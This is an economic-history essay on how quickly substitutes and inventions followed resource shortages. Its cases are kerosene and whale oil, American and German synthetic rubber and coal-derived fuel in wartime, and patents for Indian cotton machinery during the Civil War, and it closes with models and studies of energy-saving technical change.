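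Coal oil cost about 75 cents a gallon wholesale in 1860, and petroleum kerosene about 32 cents in 1862, according to McCollough and Check. Refined petroleum averaged 55 cents in Philadelphia over the inflationary 1860s, then 19 cents in the 1870s, 8 in the 1880s and 6.5 in the 1890s. Even the 1870s price was lower than that of ordinary whale oil in any year since 1804. Kerosene was thus an invention of Hicks's second kind, one that would have been profitable at the old prices if anybody had known about it. That is why people did not return to whale oil for lighting when it was cheap in later decades.

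### The war and the alcohol tax

The whaling fleet was already shrinking before the Civil War. It fell from 736 vessels in 1846 to 514 at the start of 1861, and to 263 five years later. During the war, the fleet lost more than fifty ships to Confederate raiders and other wartime hazards, and the Union government bought forty to sink in the approaches to Charleston harbour. Tower attributed at least half of the wartime decline directly to the war. But the war also reduced demand, because mills without southern cotton needed less sperm oil. Adjusted for inflation, sperm oil was cheaper in 1864 than in any year since 1843.

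According to *The whale oil myth surfaces again*, petroleum's real rival was camphene, and the government created the oil industry by taxing alcohol. Lienhard makes a similar argument in *The Whale Oil Myth*, comparing a kerosene tax of ten cents a gallon with an alcohol tax that rose as high as two dollars. Burning fluid was mostly alcohol, so a two-dollar tax would have added about $1.60 to the price of a gallon that sold for 50 cents.

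The timing weakens this argument. Critics quote $2.08 or $2.10 a gallon as though that were the rate in 1862, but by the usual account of the revenue acts the tax started at 20 cents and reached $2 only in 1865. At first it would have added about 16 cents to a gallon of burning fluid, while kerosene was taxed ten. By 1862 kerosene was already selling for less than burning fluid had cost before the war. About 70% of American mineral oil by value went abroad in 1870, where the tax gave it no advantage over local lamp fuels. The tax probably drove burning fluid off the market, but it did not create the oil industry.

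Losing the South may also have mattered, since most American turpentine came from southern pine forests. The critics' accounts leave this out, so it is hard to separate the effect of the tax from that of the war. The size of the camphene trade also seems to be unknown. The American Oil & Gas Historical Society says distillers supplied at least 90 million gallons of alcohol a year for lighting by 1860. The census of that year valued all camphene and burning fluid at $2.6 million, which would buy about 5 million gallons at 50 cents a gallon. The census may have counted some camphene as turpentine, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

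In *The Battle Over the "Midnight Oil"* (2021), Munson, a chemical engineer, finds both the free-market account and the corruption account laughable. He thinks both sides neglect what each fuel cost to make. This seems right for kerosene, which became cheap because wells and refineries could produce it at low cost.

### Did it save the whales?

The critics have a good point about public opinion. A search of American newspapers from 1858 to 1864 found over 200 articles on whale oil and no editorials complaining about its price or scarcity. But the search began after the price of ordinary whale oil had already fallen, from 80 cents in 1856 to 54 cents in 1858. The whalers' own newspaper had discussed high prices in 1851.

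Ed Conway, a British journalist, raised a different objection. The sperm whale catch grew in the twentieth century to about three times its nineteenth-century peak. Oil-burning ships could hunt in distant seas and process whales on board, and manufacturers wanted whale oil for margarine, lubricants and cosmetics. Conway argues that bans on whaling saved the whales and forced industry to find replacements.

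Messinger and Trembath, in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, accept the figures but argue that substitutes for sperm oil came before effective limits on whaling. The International Whaling Commission, founded in 1946, failed to restrain the catch for decades. Gulf Oil obtained patents on treating sperm oil and synthetic versions of it in 1939, and in 1971 lubricant makers reported that replacements were in industrial use. The United States passed its Marine Mammal Protection Act the following year, and the commission agreed a general ban only in 1982. These dates fit their argument but do not prove it. The evidence for good replacements in 1971 comes from people in the lubricant business, who could see restrictions coming, and one of them warned that few of the products matched all of sperm oil's qualities.

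Even by Messinger and Trembath's account, kerosene eased the hunting of whales only while whale oil was used mainly for lamps. Cheap fuel then made it easier to catch whales for other purposes.

McCollough and Check asked what would have happened if nobody had found petroleum until 1880. They projected the earlier relationship between American incomes and whale oil output forward and estimated a yearly catch of 12,846 baleen whales, more than the stock could replace. But they held prices constant, including those of substitutes. Gas and coal oil were already taking market share from whale oil in the 1850s without petroleum, so the estimate probably overstates the danger to whales.

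### Dating the episode

The best sign of scarcity is the rise in prices around 1850, when both oils cost more, adjusted for inflation, than in any peacetime year since 1804. The dates below are for kerosene lamp fuel made from either coal or petroleum.

| Event | Date | Years after the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity signal | about 1850 | 0 |
| Demonstration | 1854 at the latest | 4 at most |
| First plant | mid-1850s | about 5 |
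| Displacement | 1860s | 10 to 20 |

Davis and colleagues judge that petroleum replaced both coal oil and whale oil in lighting within a decade of Drake's well. In 1870 mineral oils made up half, by value, of all the whale, animal and mineral oils that Americans bought for light and lubrication. They probably passed half by volume earlier, because they were cheaper. If gas lighting is included, kerosene had not reached half of the total by value in 1870. Whale oil had nevertheless lost its majority of the market within ten years of the signal, mainly because buyers substituted gas, an old technology with a large head start.

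Replacing whale oil as a lubricant took much longer, although lubrication was the use that drove prices up. Petroleum lubricants had to be mixed with sperm, whale or vegetable oil until refiners learned to do without it, and high-quality versions became available only by the mid-1880s, some 35 years after the signal. The search for a machine oil made from coal is the part of the episode that best fits induced innovation, but it produced its intended result last, after yielding Gesner's lamp fuel along the way. People who choose the case because it ended well usually give a date only for the lamp fuel.

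## How quickly did wartime blockades produce synthetic rubber and fuel?

Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled almost all the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. The United States lost 97% of its natural rubber supply, according to Field's *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (2025). This shortage has a much clearer starting date than the whale oil shortage. Field, an economic historian, calls rubber the one strategic material for which the country had effectively no domestic source. About 70% of it went into tyres, which had no satisfactory substitute.

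Germany had been in a similar position since September 1939, when a British blockade began to cut it off from overseas rubber and oil. Both countries made synthetic rubber, and Germany also made petrol from coal.

### A few months of rubber

American manufacturers used 781,000 long tons of rubber in 1941 (a long ton is slightly more than a tonne). The country's stock peaked at 634,000 tons in April 1942, when the last ships from Asia came in, enough for less than ten months at the 1941 rate. Africa, South America and Mexico together could supply about two weeks' worth of rubber per year.

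Planting more rubber trees was too slow, because they take six or seven years to mature. Leaf blight had also ruined Henry Ford's plantations in Brazil. Guayule, a desert shrub that also contains rubber, takes four years. In 1930 Major Dwight Eisenhower had warned of a rubber shortage if the sea routes from Asia were cut, and proposed subsidising 400,000 acres of guayule, but nothing came of the proposal. Congress voted $45 million for guayule in March 1942, but farmers wanted to grow more profitable crops, and workers eventually ploughed most of it under before it could yield much.

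In August 1942 President Roosevelt appointed a committee, chaired by the financier Bernard Baruch with the presidents of Harvard and MIT, to establish the facts about the rubber supply. In *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) estimated that the armed forces and other essential users would need 842,000 tons of rubber by the beginning of 1944, not counting tyres for private cars. Stocks and imports would provide 631,000 tons. The other 211,000 had to be synthetic rubber, from an industry that hardly existed. "Normally such a development would require a dozen years," the committee wrote, and the country had less than two.

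Until the factories opened, the country depended mainly on its stockpile and on using less rubber. American rubber consumption fell by half in 1942, to 394,000 tons. The Army cut its requirements for crude rubber by about 45%. The government imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour because tyres last longer at low speeds, and in December it rationed petrol nationwide. The country had plenty of petrol, but the committee could find no other sure way to stop people wearing out their tyres.

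### How to make a substitute

Rubber trees link molecules of isoprene, which has five carbon atoms, into long tangled chains that stretch and spring back. Chemists call this linking polymerisation. They had polymerised pure isoprene in the nineteenth century, but the chains differed from those in the tree, and nobody had a cheap way to make isoprene in large quantities.

They turned instead to butadiene, a gas with four carbon atoms. The most useful recipe is to polymerise about three parts of butadiene with one part of styrene, a liquid that chemical companies already made. The Germans called the product Buna S, and the Americans called it GR-S, for "government rubber, styrene".

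Butadiene was the hard part, because it had no other commercial use and hardly anyone made it. One source was butylene, a by-product of oil refining, which turns into butadiene when it loses two hydrogen atoms:

C₄H₈ → C₄H₆ + H₂

Another was ordinary alcohol. Two molecules, each with two carbon atoms, join into one with four and lose water and hydrogen:

2C₂H₅OH → C₄H₆ + 2H₂O + H₂

Both routes need heat, a catalyst and a lot of plumbing. One planned butadiene plant required more than 600 engineering drawings.

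### What chemists knew before the war

The Soviet government's fear of blockade had already prompted some of the invention. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for the United States Senate, describes how the Russian chemist Lebedev developed a cheap way of making butadiene to win a prize his government had offered for a rubber substitute. By 1942 the Soviet Union had been making synthetic rubber for more than ten years.

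A British scheme to restrict exports pushed up the price of natural rubber in the 1920s, and German chemists hoped to break into the huge American tyre market with synthetic rubber. By the usual account, chemists at I.G. Farben, the combine that BASF and its main rivals formed in 1925, first made Buna S in 1929. In 1934 the Nazi government made synthetic rubber part of its plan for economic self-sufficiency and paid for its development.

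Germany used 5,000 tonnes of synthetic rubber in 1938, against 97,000 of natural. By 1940 it was using 40,500 tonnes of synthetic and 27,000 of natural. Synthetic thus made up more than half of new rubber within about a year of the blockade starting, although rubber reclaimed from scrap was still a larger source than either. In 1943 Germany used 90,000 tonnes of synthetic and only 4,000 of natural.

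American companies knew a good deal about Buna S because Standard Oil of New Jersey had agreements with I.G. to share patents and research. German experts visited American tyre makers in 1938 and 1939 with test results and sample tyres. In September 1939 the partners split their patents, and Standard got the rights for the United States and the British and French empires. The exchange could easily have failed. According to a 1938 Standard memorandum, I.G. hoped to sell the process to the natural rubber cartel, which would probably have suppressed it.

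American firms were also experimenting on their own. Goodrich and Goodyear had developed similar rubbers, and DuPont was selling neoprene, an oil-resistant rubber made with chlorine. In 1937 two Standard chemists invented butyl rubber, which suits inner tubes because it holds air well.

But Standard had found only an expensive way to make butadiene from oil or natural gas, and in 1940 I.G. refused to disclose how its polymerisation plants worked. As with BASF's ammonia patents in the First World War, American companies had the right to use the invention but lacked some of the knowledge they needed to do so.

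### A year lost

Standard's managers first discussed synthetic rubber with the Army and Navy Munitions Board in January 1939. In July 1940 a government committee recommended building capacity for 100,000 tons a year. In September Edward Stettinius, the head of the government's raw materials office, wrote to Roosevelt about the danger of losing Asian rubber and warned that the plants would take 18 months to build.

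The money had to come from Jesse Jones, who ran the government's lending agencies. Jones thought the proposal was too big and cancelled it in February 1941, because he would not spend public money on "expensive plants" except in an extraordinary emergency. He then allowed four demonstration plants of 2,500 tons a year each. In May his superiors pushed him into agreeing to 40,000 tons in total, but he did almost nothing about butadiene. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, nobody had begun building a butadiene plant.

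How blameworthy this was depends on how many people saw the danger. Conant and his colleagues wrote that few people had believed the country would lose 90% of its supply. Field argues that many informed people had expected it, and the warnings from Eisenhower and Stettinius support him. Their committee wanted to unite the country behind a new programme and said it would not recount past mistakes, so it had reason to be generous. Jones's position was defensible in peacetime, since natural rubber cost 20 cents a pound or less. But he was also slow to buy rubber for the stockpile because he was waiting for the price to fall.

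After Pearl Harbor the government raised its target for synthetic rubber from 400,000 tons a year in January 1942 to 800,000 in April.

### Alcohol or petroleum?

Standard had designed the original programme around butadiene from petroleum. The plan of March 1942 called for 600,000 tons of GR-S a year, with 40,000 from alcohol. Senators from farming states objected because their constituents had huge surpluses of grain that distillers could turn into alcohol. In May officials raised the amount from alcohol to 220,000 tons after finding distilling capacity they had overlooked.

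Congress went further in July by passing a bill to create a separate agency that would make rubber from farm products. Roosevelt vetoed it, arguing that the new agency could take steel and copper away from ships and ammunition to make tyres for pleasure driving, and that a drought might leave too little grain for food. The existing plan would already use almost 100 million bushels of grain.

Conant and his colleagues judged every process in the plan workable and told the government to stop changing it. They added some capacity and recommended putting an official, the "rubber czar", in charge of the whole programme. They also criticised the early failure to use known alcohol processes and the failure to accept a Soviet offer in February 1942 to share experience.

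The alcohol plants did far better. The first opened in February 1943 and the other two by August. The plant at Institute, West Virginia, which turned alcohol into finished rubber on one site, shipped its first Buna S on 31 March, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *The First Buna-S Synthetic Rubber Shipped at Institute*. The largest petroleum plant in Field's timeline opened only in February 1944, and by the end of June it had produced less than half of what it would have at its rated capacity.

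| Butadiene, short tons | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| From alcohol | 129,685 | 361,731 |
| From petroleum | 27,750 | 195,874 |

Alcohol plants were simpler and needed less equipment. Making butadiene from butylene also competed with aviation fuel, because refiners used butylene to make high-octane petrol and the air forces had first claim on it. The committee had said this conflict "need not become serious".

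Solo concluded that the country could have done almost entirely without petroleum butadiene during the war. In August 1944 the plants making butadiene from alcohol ran at 412,544 short tons a year, nearly twice their rated capacity. Another 163,000 tons of capacity would have matched the highest wartime output, reached in 1945. The government instead built 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity, which Solo considered almost pure waste for the purpose of winning the war. Field broadly agrees, and blames Standard for designing a programme that suited its postwar business.

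Their case is convincing for 1943, when speed mattered most. It is weaker against the planners of early 1942, who could not know that alcohol plants would run at twice their rated capacity or that harvests would stay good. Petroleum was also the cheaper raw material in the long run, and the peacetime industry used it.

### Output, and the limits of the new rubber

The Polymer Science Learning Center, an educational website, gives yearly figures for GR-S from 1942 on. Output in 1941 was at most a few hundred tons.

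| Year | GR-S output, tons | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | a few hundred at most | Jones cancels the large programme and allows small plants |
| 1942 | 3,721 | Japan cuts off Asian rubber; construction begins on a large scale |
| 1943 | 182,259 | Three large alcohol plants open |
| 1944 | 670,268 | Larger petroleum plants open |
| 1945 | 756,042 | Petroleum supplies more of the butadiene |

Output rose about 180-fold in two years. A plaque in Akron, Ohio, the centre of the American tyre industry, credits a "unique spirit of technical cooperation" among companies, universities and government (Historical Marker Database, *United States Synthetic Rubber Program 1939-1945*). Field thinks such accounts make the programme sound like a miracle. The growth was remarkable, but the rubber came late. The committee had called 1943 the critical year and expected 400,000 tons of Buna S, but the plants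 delivered less than half of that. They also delivered only 1,373 of the 60,000 tons of butyl rubber planned for that year.

The Allies coped with the rubber shortage partly because Soviet victories at Stalingrad and Kursk allowed them to put off the invasion of France until June 1944. Field argues that the shortage would have made a successful invasion in 1943 nearly impossible. His estimate relies on a rough guess that an earlier invasion would have needed as much extra rubber as the United States used in 1944, and he acknowledges that landing craft were also short.

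The new rubber was also worse than natural rubber for many purposes. GR-S was less plastic and less sticky, so it was harder to work, and mixtures of the two took up to a third more labour to process. GR-S also heated up more when a tyre flexed. Manufacturers could make light car tyres entirely from GR-S, but large truck and aircraft tyres still needed natural rubber. The committee believed neoprene could replace natural rubber in heavy tyres, but within five months military testers had decided to use it for tyres only as a last resort.

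Because of these defects, the shortage changed but did not end. Experts had told the committee that natural rubber would make up 10% or less of total requirements, but at the end of the war it still made up about 30%. The stock of unused synthetic rubber grew from 44,000 tons to 104,000 in the first half of 1944, while the stock of natural rubber fell to 94,000 tons by December. From January to August the factories did not have enough milling machines to process all their rubber. Later they ran short of workers, and then of carbon black, the soot that strengthens tyres.

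Natural rubber made up about 4% of the rubber Germany used in 1943, not counting reclaimed rubber, which suggests that the need for it depended partly on what users would accept. But the American war effort relied much more than Germany's on trucks and long-range aircraft, and American officials expected to run out of natural rubber in 1946 if they had to invade Japan.

### Petrol from coal

Germany's synthetic fuel took much longer. Coal has less than one hydrogen atom per carbon atom and petrol has about two, so turning coal into petrol requires adding hydrogen or removing carbon. In 1913 the German chemist Friedrich Bergius patented a way to add hydrogen. He mixed powdered coal with heavy oil and heated the mixture with hydrogen at very high pressure, which broke up the large molecules in the coal and attached hydrogen to the pieces.

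Bergius lacked the money and equipment to make the process work on a large scale. BASF, which had both, bought the rights in the mid-1920s. It had learned to handle hot hydrogen at high pressure while making ammonia, and it had a suitable site at Leuna. Its chemists still had to find catalysts that the sulphur in coal would not poison. Leuna began producing petrol in 1927, fourteen years after the patent.

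Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch, working at a coal research institute in the Ruhr, announced a different method in the mid-1920s. They treated coke with steam to make carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then passed the gases over a catalyst that built them up into hydrocarbons:

nCO + (2n+1)H₂ → CₙH₂ₙ₊₂ + nH₂O

This process worked at much lower pressure than Bergius's, but its diesel fuel and wax were better than its petrol. The first commercial plants opened in 1936, about ten years after the laboratory work.

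Fear of an oil shortage made investors interested in Bergius's process. Solo writes that Standard Oil gave I.G. shares worth $65 million under agreements made in the late 1920s, mainly for rights to the process outside Germany. The process promised to get more petrol out of crude oil and to provide a reserve if new discoveries fell behind demand. Then prospectors found enormous fields in Texas, the price of oil collapsed, and Leuna could not compete. By the usual account, the Nazi government rescued it in December 1933 by guaranteeing a price of about 18.5 pfennigs a litre, three to four times the cost of imported petrol.

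The state paid for the expansion that followed. Output peaked in early 1944 at roughly 120,000 barrels a day, most of it from Bergius's process, and supplied more than nine-tenths of the German air force's petrol. At its height, synthetic fuel provided about half of Germany's oil products, on a generous count that includes fuels such as benzol from coke ovens. Allied bombers attacked the plants from May 1944 and wrecked most of the industry within months. The plants were large and few, which made them much easier to find than a stockpile spread over many warehouses. The American synthetic fuel programme after 1973 also struggled with high costs, and it had no blockade to justify them.

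### What the war sped up, and what it cost

The table starts each case from the physical blockade. The German fuel dates are for Bergius's process, except for displacement, which counts all synthetic fuel.

| Event | American rubber | German rubber | German fuel from coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity signal | February 1942 | September 1939 | September 1939 |
| Demonstration | 1929, in Germany | 1929 | 1913 |
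| First plant | 1942 (small), 1943 (large) | by 1938 | 1927 |
| Displacement | 1944 | 1940 | about 1943 |
| Signal to displacement | 2 years | 1 year | about 4 years |
| Demonstration to displacement | 15 years | 11 years | about 30 years |

Measuring from the signal understates how long Germany took, because its government had been preparing for a blockade since at least 1934. Counting from that year, synthetic rubber took about six years to displace natural rubber, and synthetic fuel took about nine. The American interval is a better measure of how long an unprepared country takes to build up a known process in a hurry. Even so, the United States had already planned for three years, and its output had not replaced all the lost supply by 1944, when the country used 9% less rubber than in 1941.

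In all three cases, chemists had demonstrated the substitute at least ten years before the blockade. The war mainly sped up construction. If the committee was right that building the industry would normally have taken twelve years, the emergency cut the time by more than three-quarters. However, the committee's members had an interest in emphasising how hard the task was.

Some wartime work was invention in the narrower sense of improving reactions that others had already run. Union Carbide developed the process that the American alcohol plants used, which took two chemical steps instead of the Germans' four, and tyre makers learned to blend and mould synthetic rubber, which was harder to work with than natural rubber.

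New ideas often did worse in wartime. Chemists had made butyl rubber in the laboratory in 1937, but it was so hard to make at full scale that substantial production began only in late 1944. A plan to make "quick butadiene" with idle refinery equipment also disappointed, because officials approved it nearly a year late and the second-hand machinery kept failing. Tyre makers refused to adopt a better version of GR-S, later known as cold rubber, because they would have had to adjust their machines. Conant and his colleagues had frozen the choice of processes on the principle that "one cannot wait upon perfection". Freezing the choice was sensible in 1943, but it also discouraged some kinds of innovation. Solo adds that the government paid companies for research whether or not it succeeded, and that its patent agreements left them little reason to improve the technology.

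The American programme was expensive. Field puts the construction of its 51 plants at about $700 million and two years of running costs at nearly $1.5 billion, together about as much as the atomic bomb project cost. Spread over the 1.34 million tons produced during the war, the total is about 72 cents a pound, compared with 20 cents for natural rubber before Pearl Harbor. That figure includes the whole cost of the plants, although many of them made money after the war. Running costs alone come to about 49 cents a pound.

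The larger drawback may have been that the plants took steel, copper, valves, compressors and skilled builders that shipyards and ammunition factories also wanted. Solo points out that the first 200,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year might have been invaluable, while the 800,000th ton might have had no military value. The committee never compared the two. It justified the whole programme by the importance of the first tons, and the surplus of 1944 suggests that it aimed too high.

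By Field's estimate, buying and storing an extra 1.34 million tons of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million. That may be too low, because the United States imported about a million tons in 1941, its largest stockpiling year before the cut-off, so buying another 1.34 million would probably have raised the price. Rubber also keeps for only three to five years. But even if the price of rubber had doubled, the stockpile would have cost about $1.4 billion, well below the $2.2 billion spent on synthetic rubber, and it would have been ready when imports stopped. The disadvantage is that someone would have had to decide to pay for it in peacetime, while rubber was cheap.

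## How soon do inventors respond when an input becomes scarce or dear?

How soon inventors respond to a shortage is a different question from how fast a country can build plants. Case histories are a poor guide to it because people tend to write up the shortages that led to inventions. Economists have instead counted patents or inferred the state of technology from prices and quantities. Most start from a theory about which inputs inventors choose to improve.

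### Scarce inputs and abundant ones

The standard version of the theory comes from Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*. In his model, machine makers can invest in new designs for either of two inputs. Each design works with only one of them, and its inventor holds the patent for ever. The value of a design is

V = β × p^(1/α) × Z ÷ r

where Z is the quantity of the input that the machine works with, p is the price of the goods made from that input, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants.

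Scarcity changes this value in two opposite ways. Goods made from the scarce input become more expensive, so p rises and a machine that gets more out of the input is worth more. Acemoglu calls this the price effect. But Z falls, so there is less material for the machines to work on and the inventor sells fewer of them, which is the market size effect.

Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily users switch between the two inputs when their relative price changes. An elasticity of 2 means that when one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other, users cut their relative use of it by about 2%.

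Call the supplies of the scarce and abundant inputs S and A, and the number of designs for each N_S and N_A. The price effect, p_S ÷ p_A raised to the power 1/α, is proportional to (N_S × S ÷ N_A × A)^(−1/σ), because goods become cheaper as producers make more of them. Multiplying it by S ÷ A, the market size effect, gives the relative value of a design for the scarce input. Inventors keep adding designs for whichever input pays better until neither does, which happens when

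N_S ÷ N_A = k × (S ÷ A)^(σ − 1)

The constant k depends on how costly it is to invent for each input and how much consumers want each product.

Suppose the two inputs are energy and machinery, which are hard to substitute for each other (the elasticity of substitution is 0.5). If the supply of energy halves relative to machinery, S ÷ A is 0.5 and the exponent is −0.5, so N_S ÷ N_A rises to 1.41 times its old value. Inventors focus on saving energy because people still need it and will pay a lot to use less.

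Suppose the inputs are two similar grades of cotton with an elasticity of 3, so the exponent is 2. If the supply of one grade halves, N_S ÷ N_A falls to a quarter of its earlier value. Spinners switch to the plentiful grade, so inventors design machines for it.

In the same model, the relative price of the scarce input is proportional to (S ÷ A)^(−1/σ) before inventors respond and to (S ÷ A)^(σ − 2) once they have responded fully. The table shows what happens when relative supply halves, with all figures given as multiples of their original values.

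| Elasticity of substitution | Designs for the scarce input, relative to the abundant one | Relative price of the scarce input, before new designs | Relative price of the scarce input, after new designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.50 |

When the elasticity is 0.5, the scarce input is cheaper than it would be without invention but still costs almost three times as much as before. When the elasticity is above 2, invention raises demand for the abundant input so much that its relative price ends up higher than before the shortage. Acemoglu calls this strong induced bias.

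The theory partly answers Salter, who saw no reason for a firm to save one input rather than another. An inventor who sells machines cares how much customers will pay for each kind and how many they will buy, and both depend on which input is scarce. But the formula only describes where technology ends up after everyone has adjusted, so we need evidence to tell whether that takes two years or forty.

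### The cotton shortage of 1861 to 1865

The best test of the theory is the American Civil War, which began in April 1861. In 1860 the South had supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton, and India 17%. The Union navy blockaded the southern ports, loosely at first and then more tightly. The output of British mills fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut. Government hardly intervened in the cotton market, so this case, unlike wartime rubber, shows what private inventors do on their own.

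Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used the episode to test both of Acemoglu's main predictions. He first answered the historian Eugene Brady, who had blamed the slump on a glut of cotton goods in 1860 and 1861, on the grounds that mills still held large stocks of raw cotton relative to imports. Hanlon argued that imports and the mills' stocks both fell too much for Brady to be right.

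Mills turned to Indian cotton, which was hard to use. Its seeds were small and clung to the fibre. The churka, a hand-operated Indian machine for removing them, was slow and often did the job badly, while the American saw gin cut up the fibres. Indian cotton was also dirty, partly because middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase its weight. Shippers pressed it so tightly that the fibres were hard to separate.

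Three kinds of machine dealt with these problems. Gins remove the seeds, openers and scutchers loosen the fibres and beat out dirt, and carding machines clean and thoroughly separate the fibres. Hanlon collected British patents from about 1,500 pages of printed records and compared these three kinds with 19 others used to prepare and spin fibre.

Before the war the three groups accounted for about 4–6% of the patents. Their share began to rise in 1861, passed 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. Relative to patents for the other machines, patents in these groups were about three times as numerous during the war as before and after it. To check that this was not chance, Hanlon estimated the wartime rise for all 1,540 possible sets of three groups from the 22. Almost none matched the rise for the Indian cotton machines. The increase was also statistically significant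 in a much more cautious test, though only just.

The simplest improvements came first. Patents for removing dirt in carding machines rose earliest, those for openers and scutchers peaked in 1862–63, and those for gins peaked in 1863–64. Mills could often fit a carding improvement to a machine they already owned. During the war, Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, received 53 orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. The firm had not made gins before the war, because American planters bought American-made ones and Indian farmers used the churka.

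Dobson & Barlow then went through four gin designs in four years. It started with the Excelsior, followed by the Macarthy, which shared its name with a roller gin patented in the United States in 1840. The firm filed a gin patent in November 1863 and introduced its Improved Portable Hand Gin in December, which sold less well. It filed two more patents in January 1865 and soon began switching to the Knife Roller Gin. The dates are consistent with the patents covering these machines, but Hanlon cannot prove that they did. If the Macarthy was the 1840 design, at least one of the four designs was already about twenty years old.

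The new machinery probably saved cotton. Using industry figures for the weight of raw cotton that mills bought and the weight of yarn they spun, Hanlon estimated that mills wasted about 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862, compared with 9.6% for other cotton. By 1866–68 the estimate for Indian cotton had fallen to 15.5–17.9%, an improvement of 19–30%. Some of this improvement may have come from better handling of the crop in India, which Thomas Ellison credited in his 1886 history of the cotton trade. However, a Bombay newspaper complained in 1862 that high prices were encouraging merchants to adulterate their cotton even more.

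Hanlon's second test was of relative prices. Indian cotton at first became much cheaper relative to American cotton, and early in 1862 its relative price was the lowest of the period from 1855 to 1876. The relative price began to recover in October 1862, returned to its pre-war level in 1863, and stayed at or above that level until the mid-1870s, although India's share of British cotton imports had risen from 17% in 1860 to 74% in 1862. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but the trade was too small to attract inventors, and their relative prices mostly stayed low.

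The formula predicts a return to the old relative price if the elasticity is about 2. The economist Douglas Irwin had estimated it at 1.96 by a different method. Hanlon's estimates were above 5.5, which would imply a relative price far higher than the one he observed, but they are imprecise and rest on few years of data.

The recovery began suspiciously early, before gin patents had peaked. Hanlon answers that inventors had already patented many carding and opening improvements, that traders knew more were coming, and that merchants could store cotton for up to a year. This is plausible, but waste rose sharply in 1862, so expectations or some other cause must have caused much of the early recovery. Hanlon also allows that machine makers may have learned by experience as they switched to making equipment for Indian cotton, rather than investing in research because it would be profitable. This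 would weaken the evidence for Acemoglu's model, although scarcity would still have caused the inventions.

Expectations that cotton would stay scarce also help explain why inventors responded, even though most wars end within a few years. In August 1862 The Economist suggested that cotton from the southern states might be scarcer and more expensive "for some time to come and perhaps for ever". Many people in Britain doubted that the South could produce as much cotton without slavery.

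The cotton shortage gives two sets of dates, one for Indian cotton as a substitute for American and one for the machines that made Indian cotton easier to use.

| Event | Indian cotton | New machines for Indian cotton |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity signal | April 1861 | April 1861 |
| Demonstration | long before the war | from 1861, judging by patents |
| First plant | long before the war | by 1862 |
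| Displacement | 1862 | unknown |

Indian cotton rose from 7% of the cotton British mills used in 1860 to 59% in 1862, so it displaced American cotton before most of the new gins existed. But the mills used much less cotton in 1862 and could not get enough of any kind. Nobody seems to have recorded how much of the Indian crop went through the new machines. Inventors had a large head start because Britain had the world's leading textile machinery industry, with customers who urgently wanted its help.

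### Patents and energy prices

Energy fits the first row of the table better than cotton does. A factory cannot quickly replace much of its fuel with extra machinery, so the theory predicts that inventors will work on ways to save energy when it becomes expensive.

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices and better existing knowledge to build on both led to more energy patents. An earlier version of the paper, Popp (1998), describes the data, which include more than 40,000 patents in 22 fields, half of them for supplying energy, such as solar power, and half for using less of it, such as recovering waste heat from factories. Popp dated each patent by its application, because the grant comes later, and measured energy patents as a share of all patents, because the total rose and fell for other reasons.

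Patent applications jumped in most of the fields during the energy crises of the 1970s. They were most strongly correlated with the energy price in the same year, and the correlation weakened quickly for prices from earlier years. The exceptions were fuel cells, the use of waste as fuel, and continuous casting, an energy-saving way to make steel.

Some inventors thus responded almost at once, but the full response took longer. As the 2002 article is usually summarized, a little more than half of the full effect of a price rise on patenting comes within five years.

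Patenting in most fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, because inventors found the easier ideas first and each later invention was harder to make. He measured this by how often later patents cited earlier ones, a sign of how useful the earlier work was. He rejected fading political support for energy research as the cause because the decline began under President Carter, when he judged that support was at its highest. If Popp is right, keeping the price high does not keep inventors producing at the same rate.

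Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied industries in 18 OECD countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, firms produced 3.4% more green inventions, measured by patents, and the ratio of green to other inventions was 4.8% higher. The effect was larger at longer lags between price and invention. This seems to conflict with Popp's correlations, which were strongest for the current year. Perhaps a sudden price rise prompts people to patent ideas they already have, while new research takes years to produce results. The studies also cover different countries and kinds of patent, so the difference may have more than one cause.

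Both studies suggest that inventors respond much less than proportionally to price. If the relationship Ley and colleagues found held for very large price changes, which is doubtful, doubling energy prices would increase green patents by only about a quarter.

### Efficiency after the oil shocks

Patents show what inventors were working on. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson's *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021) looks instead at how much output the American economy got from its fossil fuel. It concludes that energy-saving technical change began to grow rapidly when the oil shocks hit in the 1970s.

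They could not observe technology directly, so they inferred it from prices and quantities. In their 2019 working paper, Hassler and colleagues treat the economy as combining fossil energy with a bundle of capital and labour. The level of energy-saving technology is then

A_e = (q ÷ e) × (s ÷ γ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

where q is output, e is fossil energy use, s is the share of output spent on fossil energy, γ is a constant, and σ is the short-run elasticity of substitution between energy and the bundle. From 1949 onwards the energy share moved almost in step with the energy price. If firms could easily have used less energy when it became dear, spending on it would have risen much less. They therefore concluded that σ is close to zero, and used 0.02 for their first estimates.

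With σ at 0.02, the exponent in the formula is about −0.02, so even doubling the energy share changes the result by 1.4%. The measure is therefore almost the same as output per unit of fossil energy. The measure grew by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009, a rate that doubles it in about 28 years.

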